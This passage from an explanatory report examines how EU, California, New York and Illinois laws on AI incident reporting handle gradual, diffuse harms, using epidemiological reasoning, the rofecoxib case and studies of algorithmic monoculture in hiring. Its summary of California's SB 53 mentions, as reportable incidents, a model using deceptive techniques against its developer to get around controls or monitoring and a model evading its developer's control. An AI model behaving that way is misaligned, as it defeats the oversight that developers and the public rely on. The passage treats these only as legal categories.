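The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The same applies to high-risk systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A single office might more easily connect similar reports from several countries, though national authorities must in any case notify the Commission of every serious incident they learn of.

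### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty. It applies whether or not a use is high-risk, so it can cover the conversational chatbots that Article 73 usually leaves out.

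Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Code has the same two-, ten- and fifteen-day reporting deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

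This timetable describes serious harm to health as "mental or physical", so a company could have to report a severe depression that deepened over months of chatbot use if it learned of the case and had reason to think its model had contributed. Milder dependence would still not count as "serious".

A company may also report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest. For example, it could file one report if forty users suffered breakdowns of the same kind. But each breakdown must be a serious incident on its own, so a company cannot combine thousands of minor harms into one reportable incident. The AI Incident Database's variants have the same limitation.

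Finally, the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within sixty days after that. A standing condition has no point of resolution, so the updates would continue indefinitely. A regulator might find them more useful than any single report, since they could show whether the problem was getting worse. But the Code's drafters presumably had in mind incidents that end, and the updates would begin only if the company first accepted that a serious incident had occurred.

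Companies also have a duty under the Code to assess systemic risks in advance, but this does not make a gradual harm a reportable incident.

### California's "single incident"

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers far fewer cases. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law currently covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

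A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the statute recognises four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. a "catastrophic risk", as the statute defines it, comes true and does harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is injured as a result;
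4. a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Two of the four depend on the definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

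Summaries of the law often leave out some of these details. The fourth kind of incident requires no harm at all, and the second can consist of financial loss, but ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* states that companies have to report only in cases of physical harm. SB 53 also has a second definition of "critical safety incident", in a part that protects whistleblowers, which includes the theft of model weights even if it leads only to property damage. A writer who used that definition would overstate the scope of the reporting duty.

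The words "single incident" exclude most cumulative harms. Suppose sixty people in different cities were seriously injured over two years, each after following bad medical advice from the same chatbot. The total exceeds fifty, but it would be hard to call these injuries a single incident. Even if all sixty had been injured on one day, the developer would have no duty to report, because giving bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

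Small losses that add up are most likely to be reportable when they come from fraud. If an unsupervised AI agent built on a frontier model ran a scam that took ten dollars each from 150 million people over a year, it would be theft by false pretence, which the statute expressly includes. The losses would total $1.5 billion. The statute doesn't define "single incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one continuous scheme is one incident, while the developer could argue that there were 150 million. The outcome would matter for diffuse financial harm, but few gradual harms resemble this one.

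Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also use the state's reporting system, but only for critical safety incidents, and the system must ask for the date of the incident.

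The statute's opening findings are more ambitious, describing incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after companies have released it, which would include slow effects. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk" are not on the list, so the yearly review may change which companies have to report without covering what they report.

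### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that it adopts some of California's key definitions but allows 72 hours for an incident report instead of fifteen days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make detailed rules.

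Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amended act now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the contents of a report, which are the same four items as California's: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

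Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in more urgent cases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to adopt a safety framework or undergo independent audits until a year later.

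SB 315 adds a reporting duty, but not for a new kind of harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and likely to work as a national standard. Illinois will publish combined figures on the incidents it reviews, along with recommended updates to the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Those recommendations could eventually include a wider definition of reportable incidents, but until the law adopts one, the figures will cover only critical safety incidents. They may also be too small to show a trend, because these laws apply to so few companies.

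### A hiring tool under each law

Suppose a company sells CV-screening software to 400 employers in several EU countries. Among equally qualified applicants, the software recommends 20 per cent of those under fifty for interview, but only 18 per cent of those over fifty. An employer with 250 older applicants a year would interview 45 of them instead of 50. Chance alone often moves a number like that by six in either direction, so the employer would have no reason to suspect anything. Across 400 such employers, 100,000 older applicants would lose about 2,000 interviews a year, far too many to be due to chance.

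The software is high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use. Article 73 will apply if the company puts the software on the market after 2 December 2027, or significantly redesigns an older version after that date.

The next condition is that there was an incident or a malfunction. The company could argue that the software was built to find applicants who resembled successful employees, and did so. A regulator could respond that software meant to select on merit malfunctions when it marks people down for their age. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but the Act does not settle the question.

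Of the four outcomes, only (c) is plausible. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, although an employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages older people. The gap would therefore have to be unlawful as well as measurable. The software can lead to the breach indirectly, so it doesn't matter that employers made the final decisions. The company also doesn't have to identify which 2,000 people missed an interview. Article 73 requires a likely causal link between the system and the incident, which a comparison of 100,000 applications could establish even though no single rejection could.

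Someone still has to compare the hiring tool's results by applicants' age, and the harm is most likely to go unreported because of this step. The reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of the harm, and no single employer has enough applicants to detect it. The software company might, if it can collect results and applicants' ages from its customers. Providers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias, but the rules for employers are looser. The Omnibus lets employers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict safeguards, but this permission expressly creates no obligation to look for it.

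If the company does find the gap, it probably has to report it. Because employers in several countries are involved, the infringement may well be widespread, in which case the company would have two days to report it. If its software ran on another firm's general-purpose model, that firm could also have a duty under Article 55, but only if it learned of the problem and had reason to think its model had contributed. A model developer normally has no access to an employer's interview records.

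The same software meets almost none of California's conditions for a mandatory report. It may not be a frontier model or run on one, and it kills and injures nobody. Lost interviews are not clearly a loss of property, and they result from thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident. Removing the words "single incident" from the statute would still not make the harm to older applicants reportable, because unfair ranking isn't one of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

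The result would almost certainly be the same in New York and Illinois. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act's focus on catastrophic risk with the many state laws and proposals about bias and discrimination, and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) draws the same contrast for SB 315. An older applicant in Chicago might have a claim under discrimination law, but she would first have to suspect that the software had treated her differently.

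## How can a large harm produce no recognisable victim?

The older applicants in that example lost about 2,000 interviews a year, but none of them could show that the software was to blame. The biased software refused interviews to 82,000 of the 100,000 older applicants, and fair software would have refused 80,000. For any one of the 82,000, the odds are about forty to one that fair software would have refused her too. Even if she had all these figures, she would have to conclude that the bias had probably made no difference to her.

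Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness in populations, have long faced this problem with drugs, tobacco and industrial chemicals, and their measures work just as well for harms from software.

### A common illness and a rare one

The background rate is how often an outcome would occur in a group over a given period if its members did not use the product. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate among users divided by the background rate, so an RR of 2 means the product doubles the risk. The excess fraction is the share of users' cases that are extra, and it equals (RR − 1)/RR. If the RR is 3, users have three cases for every one that would have happened anyway, so two of the three are extra.

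*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) says that a treatment has an effect on a person if the outcome would have been different without it. Nobody can observe the same person both using a product and not using it, so there is usually no objective way to identify an effect from a single case. Höfler's exception is a bullet in a body that experts can match to a gun, though even then the victim might have died of heart failure just as the gun went off. For most other questions, researchers have to compare groups, which gives them only an average effect.

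Suppose ten million people use a chatbot for a year, and it raises their rates of two illnesses. One is depression severe enough to need treatment, which would have affected 1 per cent of them without the chatbot. The other is a very rare delusion. All the figures are invented.

| | Depression | Rare delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the chatbot | 100,000 | 10 |
| Actual cases | 110,000 | 210 |
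| Extra cases | 10,000 | 200 |
| Relative risk | 1.1 | 21 |
| Excess fraction | About 9% | About 95% |

The chatbot adds fifty times as many cases of depression as of delusion, but the delusions are much easier to notice. Only one user in a million would normally develop the delusion in a year, so a psychiatrist might never see a case in her career. If two such patients arrived in the same month, she would ask what they had in common. But if 1,000 of her patients use the chatbot, she can expect eleven to be depressed instead of ten. That difference could easily be due to chance, so she would have no reason to look for a common cause.

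More reporting would not solve this. Suppose one in ten people with each illness blamed the chatbot and filed a report, whatever the true cause. The database would receive 21 reports of delusions, about 20 of them correct. It would also receive 11,000 reports of depression, 10,000 of them mistaken, and its editors could not tell which 1,000 were correct.

Comparing users with non-users could reveal the extra depression. By the standard formula, a study would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. A company with ten million users could find enough people, but it would also have to learn which of them had become depressed.

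A large sample reduces chance error but doesn't remove differences between the groups being compared. For example, lonely people may be more likely both to use a chatbot for company and to become depressed. A slight difference of this kind could account for the whole gap when the relative risk is only 1.1, but it would be very unlikely to account for a relative risk of 21.

### From a group to one person

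The excess fraction can be read as a 9 per cent chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's depression only if three conditions hold. The RR has to measure the chatbot's effect and not some other difference between users and non-users. Nothing else about her case can make the chatbot a more or less likely cause than it is for the average user. The chatbot must also only add cases, without preventing any or bringing forward illnesses that would have come later.

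If these conditions hold, half of the cases among users are extra when the RR is exactly 2, and more than half are when it is above 2. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, argues that an RR above 2 can therefore establish causation on the balance of probabilities, provided that the plaintiff is typical and no other evidence suggests otherwise. According to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer*, some national insurance schemes similarly treat a cancer as work-related if exposure at work doubled the person's risk.

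Experts often describe a probability above 50 per cent as "more likely than not". *A review of causal inference in forensic medicine* warns that such phrases can mislead a court about how objective and reliable the analysis was. The calculation is only as reliable as the study that produced the relative risk.

By this test, all 210 people with the delusion could claim that the chatbot probably caused it, and it did cause about 200 of those cases. None of the 110,000 people with depression could make the same claim, although the chatbot had made 10,000 of them ill. A court that judged each depression case separately would reach the most probable answer every time, but it would reject the claims of all 10,000 people the chatbot had made ill.

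The EU AI Act requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. That would be hard to deny for the delusion, but a provider could argue that a 9 per cent chance of having caused any individual case of depression is too low. A regulator could answer that, with 110,000 cases, the chatbot almost certainly caused some of them. The Act's reference to "a person" gives the provider's argument some force, but accepting it would mean that a company could know it had made 10,000 people ill and not have to report it.

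Even when the risk ratio is below 2, the product may be more likely than not to have caused a particular illness. Ordinary risk ratios compare how many people have fallen ill by the end of a study. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains that this comparison treats people as background cases if they would have fallen ill by then anyway, even if the product made them ill sooner.

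*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme example with two exposed people, each of whom has an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later but before it ends. The other pair survive. One of the two people in each group has died by the end, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened the exposed person's death.

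Prevention can hide harm as well. If the chatbot made 15,000 people depressed and kept 5,000 others from becoming depressed, the total would rise by only 10,000. For both reasons, *Epidemiological evidence in law* rightly treats the excess fraction as a lower bound on the probability of causation. The paper concludes that when the RR is below 2, population figures cannot settle whether causation is more likely than not, and any answer has to come from other evidence about the person. A user's chat logs might provide such evidence, for instance if the chatbot had repeatedly discouraged her from seeing her friends.

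### Rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, increased the rate of heart attacks and strokes, which were already common. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved it in 1999, and doctors prescribed it for arthritis and acute pain because it damaged the stomach less than older drugs did. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because of this risk. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

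Doctors and patients could report suspected side effects throughout those five years. For *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues went back through the World Health Organization's international database of these reports. The first report they found of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause arrived at the end of 2003. The reports crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market.

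The database eventually held 2,422 of these reports, and 93 per cent concerned heart attacks from before the withdrawal. Patadia and colleagues think that publicity, and possibly lawyers, prompted people to report them afterwards. Their search used only a few medical terms, so it may have missed earlier reports under other names. Still, the delay is understandable, because arthritis already raises the risk of heart disease, and a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame a painkiller.

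The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to find out whether rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. It followed 8,076 patients for nine months. *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib*, by the US advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that in the results published in 2000, 0.4 per cent of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen. But no group in the trial took a placebo, and *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that VIGOR's investigators suggested naproxen might have protected the heart, as aspirin does. The relative risk was about 4, but there was no agreement on the background rate.

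*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered the risk in 2001 and required only label precautions, which many scientists thought too weak. The labels carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes from April 2002.

A placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe, designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, finally gave a clear answer. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that the trial randomly assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to a placebo. A committee that did not know which patients had taken the drug reviewed every possible heart attack, stroke or other event involving a blood clot. It confirmed 46 events in the rofecoxib group and 26 in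 the placebo group, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year.

The RR was 1.92, so the excess fraction was 48 per cent. At the placebo group's rate, the patients on rofecoxib would have had about 24 events instead of 46. Nobody could tell which 22 patients had the extra events. On these figures, a typical patient on rofecoxib in the trial who had a heart attack would narrowly have failed the "more likely than not" test. The result was also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the RR of 1.19 to 3.11, which corresponds to an excess fraction of 16 to 68 per cent.

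Medical records gave similar evidence. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied 1.4 million Californians who had taken painkillers of this general type. Of these, 8,143 were hospitalised with a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease, and only 68 of them were taking rofecoxib at the time. Examining the cases one by one would not have revealed the drug's effect. But when Graham's team compared them with similar patients who had stayed well, the odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib, a rival drug. At high doses they were 3.58 times as high, though that figure was based on only ten cases.

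Patadia and colleagues found a strong signal for rofecoxib by the third quarter of 2000 in European health records covering about 30 million people. Their method did not adjust for other differences between patients, and the records would have taken another six to twelve months to reach researchers. Moslemzadeh and colleagues analysed British general practice records in two ways. When they compared patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, current use of rofecoxib raised the risk by 18 per cent, an excess fraction of 15 per cent. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use some months earlier, the increase was 83 per cent, an excess fraction of 45 per cent. Either method would have detected the risk within three years of the drug's launch.

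### How many people did it harm?

Graham's team estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They took relative risks of 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses from Merck's trials and applied them to the number of prescriptions. The background rate came from other studies and ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 cases per 1,000 people per year, which accounts for nearly all the spread in the estimate.

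The relative risks are also open to question. The California study's own ratios, 3.58 for high doses and 1.47 for standard doses compared with celecoxib, were lower than those from the trials. Using them in the same calculation would cut the estimate by nearly half. Researchers also disagreed about when the danger began. In APPROVe, the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months, which would suggest that people who took rofecoxib for a few weeks were safe. Graham and colleagues replied that the trial had too few early events to show a difference. Their own patients had taken the drug for less than four months, on average, before they fell ill. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clear increase only after three months of continuous use.

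Estimates of deaths vary even more. Graham's team applied a national fatality rate of 44 per cent, which would mean roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths, but only 27 per cent of the cases in their own data were fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks and about 10,000 deaths. This is partly because Graham's figures include sudden deaths outside hospital, whereas about one in ten of the Californians who reached hospital with a heart attack died. The numbers also change as people repeat them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes to Graham's team an estimate of up to 120,000 events, with 40,000 to 60,000 deaths.

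In the largest estimate, Moslemzadeh and colleagues note that 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe could translate into 1.3 million among everyone worldwide who took rofecoxib. That is probably too high, because it assumes that a person who took the drug for a month after an operation had the same extra risk as a patient in a three-year trial.

Despite these disputes, more than twenty years later researchers have a fairly good idea that the drug harmed tens of thousands of Americans or more. They still cannot say which of the people who fell ill would have stayed well without it.

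### Losses too small to report

Heart attacks are serious, but it was difficult to trace them to rofecoxib. The cause of the online grocer's overcharges is certain, but each customer lost only twenty cents. If a law required the grocer to report any error that cost a customer more than $100, it would report nothing, although it had overcharged customers by $200,000 in total. Lowering the threshold to $1 would still produce no reports, and removing it would produce a million reports of twenty-cent losses.

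The grocer could calculate the total from its own sales records in an afternoon, without a control group or an estimate of a background rate. A rule that applied the threshold to the total would therefore catch this harm. The rule would do little to help catch depression or heart attacks, because each case is already serious enough to report.

Small contributions to harm can also build up within one person, and these are harder to add. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that many of the people in recent news stories who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots had exchanged thousands of messages with them. Suppose a company scores each message for danger from 0 to 10 and investigates anything above 7. It would never investigate a user who receives three thousand messages that each score 2. Adding up the scores wouldn't solve this, because a total of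 6,000 might describe a person in crisis or someone who enjoys gloomy fiction. The company would have to find out how the user was doing, which message scores don't measure.

### Losses that victims cannot see

People can also suffer a serious loss with a fairly certain cause and not know about it. For example, a bank might normally refuse 5 per cent of well-qualified mortgage applicants, while its software refuses 50 per cent of those from one district. The RR is 10 and the excess fraction is 90 per cent. Any of the refused applicants from that district could make a strong case if they knew how the bank treated everybody else, but each has only their own refusal letter.

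In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out that people may not know whether a decision wronged them until someone compares it with other people's experiences. They propose pooling many individual reports about a single system to make that comparison possible, but some people still have to feel wronged enough to send the first reports.

Disclosure would help these applicants a great deal. If the bank had to publish its refusal rates by district, they would know at once that something was wrong. Disclosure would help the chatbot's depressed users much less, because each would learn only that there was a 9 per cent chance that the chatbot had caused her depression. The grocer's customers would learn exactly what they had lost, but most would not think the loss worth reporting.

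### What a few good cases can do

A reporting system can be useful without receiving every case or proving what caused any of them, because a few well-documented reports can be enough to make someone look for a pattern. Dai and colleagues observe that lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination in hiring and housing are often class actions, brought on behalf of a whole group, but begin with individuals who act on their own experience. News stories about a handful of suicides also led to lawsuits against chatbot companies and drew attention to a much larger number of conversations. *A pragmatic classification framework* uses chatbots' responses to people at risk of self-harm as its case study.

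Good case reports can also make a search more efficient. Both later studies of health records started with the right drug and the right illness, because these were already known from the scandal. A researcher in 2000 who tested every drug against every illness would have had to sort the true signal from many false alarms. With one detailed report explaining how a product might cause an illness, she would have known where to look first.

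This is a good argument for collecting individual reports, but the rofecoxib case shows its limits. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions, and reports are especially poor at revealing increases in common illnesses. The harm from rofecoxib came to light because researchers routinely recorded heart attacks in trials about the stomach and bowel. Makers of general-purpose chatbots do not have to run such trials before release. A striking case also tends to lead researchers to more cases like it. A suicide may prompt a study of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, but it is much less likely to prompt anyone to check whether 1.1 per cent of users are depressed instead of 1 per cent.

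## How can AI cause harm when no single system is at fault?

Rofecoxib was one drug from one company, so once researchers suspected it, they knew which patients to study. Ecosystem-wide harms are harder to trace because every AI system involved may do what its maker and users want, while the damage comes from their combined effects.

### Ten employers, one model

Suppose a million people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer rejects 30 per cent of them. If the employers decide independently, an applicant's chance of ten rejections is 0.3 to the tenth power, so about six people in the million are rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same screening model, they reject the same 300,000 people. Each employer turns away 300,000 applicants in both cases, so its own records would look normal.

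Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) mention that a shared algorithm could lock some people out of work, but their main result is about employers. They proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of the people hired, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one person each. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or an algorithmic ranking that is identical for both firms.

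A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Three people apply to two firms, and one applicant is far better than the others. Each firm's recruiters, working independently of the other firm's, rank her first 60 per cent of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks her first 80 per cent of the time and last otherwise. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
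|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each has a 40 per cent chance of hiring her. Each would have had a 42 per cent chance if both had kept their recruiters. If one firm's recruiters overlook her, the other's may still notice her, but an error in the shared algorithm can make both firms miss her.

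Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate human rankings are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. In the example, though, a shared algorithm that was right more than 84 per cent of the time would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a similar hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

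### Who gets rejected everywhere

The effect on applicants needs a different measure. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In the example of the ten employers, the ratio would be about 50,000.

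In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in real decisions. They obtained pymetrics' records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers. Pymetrics screened applicants with online games between 2018 and 2022. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model compared each applicant's play with that of at least 50 people already in the job. On average, the software declined to recommend 42 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

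Of the people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10 per cent for all four, and of those who applied for ten, it rejected 4 per cent for all ten. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate, those figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate instead and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. Nearly 36,000 people applied for four positions, but only 522 applied for exactly ten, so the 4 per cent represents about twenty people. The company also kept game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year.

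For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were as common as they would be if each company decided independently. But the economists had made the applications about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every company to turn down. Real applicants vary more, and separate human recruiters would often reject the same ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how much of the repeated rejection was deserved.

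When the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models for the study, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But applicants had to apply widely enough to get one. People choosing among positions similar to those they had already tried would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

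Employers now also use language models to read CVs. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten openly available models from different companies. They invented 760 vacancies, each with two applicants, and asked every model which applicant to call for interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They also compared each model's base version, trained only to predict text, with its post-trained version, which the developer had taught to follow instructions.

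The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6 per cent for the base versions to 17.3 per cent after post-training. It would be 0.1 per cent if each model chose at random, and 50 per cent if the models always agreed, because they had to reject one of two applicants each time. Much of the added agreement probably arose because post-trained models were better at matching skills and degrees to the vacancy. But post-training also made eight of the ten less favourable to older applicants, and the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. In the one model family whose training could be followed stage by stage, the stage that added the age bias also improved the model's choices the most.

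Older applicants lost a few interviews at each employer because of the CV-screening tool discussed earlier, but they could still apply to firms that used another product. Applying elsewhere would help much less if the other products had the same bias. Bone and colleagues' applicants were artificial, and the models were small enough to run on a single processor, so the figures may not match those for the software employers buy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that somewhat more applicants were rejected by every employer when simulated employers all chose the latest models, or models from one company, than when they picked models at random.

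Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared hiring algorithm changes who is out of work, but there is no reason to expect it to change how many people are. If ten employers have 100 vacancies between them, they will fill all 100 whichever software they use, since once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the top remaining candidate at the next. They also argue that discrimination might be easier to detect if everyone's results depended on a single ranking.

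The objection works well against the claim that monoculture causes unemployment. It also shows that the example of the ten employers assumes they have room for everyone who passes. But even if the total number of people out of work didn't change, the same people could stay out of work for longer. Bommasani and colleagues worry about this because long unemployment damages people's health and makes employers less likely to interview them.

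### Fewer first jobs

Employers can also change a labour market together without sharing any software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records that ADP processes for US employers to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

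Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three groups over the same period. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

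The gap arose entirely because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs left or lost them less often than before. A firm that takes on eight trainees instead of ten has made an ordinary business decision, and the other two people will never know that they would have been hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The difference for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations was 18 percentage points, but it halved once they accounted for the share of people in each occupation with degrees. Something else may have gone wrong for graduates, or AI may be best at what universities teach. National survey data for 2022 to 2024 show a gap of only 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional,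 financial and information services.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. New employees are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. The occupations most suited to remote work are largely those most exposed to AI (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). In a study that looks only at AI, the effect of remote work could therefore appear to be an effect of AI.

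Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires going to junior staff. By 2025, that share had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations that scored much higher on either measure. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often could have been due to chance. The timing also fits this result, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released (Deming, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*).

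Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same test on their payroll data and got a different result. Allowing for remote work only reduced their 18-point difference to 15 points, and young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller. They add that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after the pandemic. Some of the disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and judged seniority by role and work history instead of age. The two teams also measured different outcomes. A firm that hires more senior people lowers the junior share of its hires even if it hires as many juniors as before.

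The gap is well established among the firms in ADP's sample, but its cause is uncertain. Both explanations could be partly right, and they may be connected, because there is some evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

### Writing that becomes more alike

AI may have a similar collective effect on culture. A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Bone and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, made language models' output significantly more alike on creative tasks such as storytelling. The finding is about the models' output, and whether people's own work also becomes more uniform depends on how much of a model's suggestions they keep.

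Suppose 1,000 pupils each write a story with a chatbot's help. Every story gets a better mark than the pupil would have earned alone, but 300 of them are about a lonely lighthouse keeper. A teacher who reads only one story will find nothing wrong with it, because the sameness is visible only when stories are compared. A researcher could measure it by scoring how similar each pair of stories is, averaging the scores, and comparing that average with the average for stories that similar pupils wrote unaided.

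### What a report would have to name

For each of these effects, the table shows what a reporter could enter as the system, event and victim, and which figure would reveal the effect instead.

| | Repeated rejection | Fewer first jobs | More uniform writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | One vendor's model, or several models that agree | Every AI tool used in the exposed occupations, if AI is the cause | Every chatbot that people write with |
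| Event | None, only separate routine rejections | None, only vacancies that nobody advertised | None |
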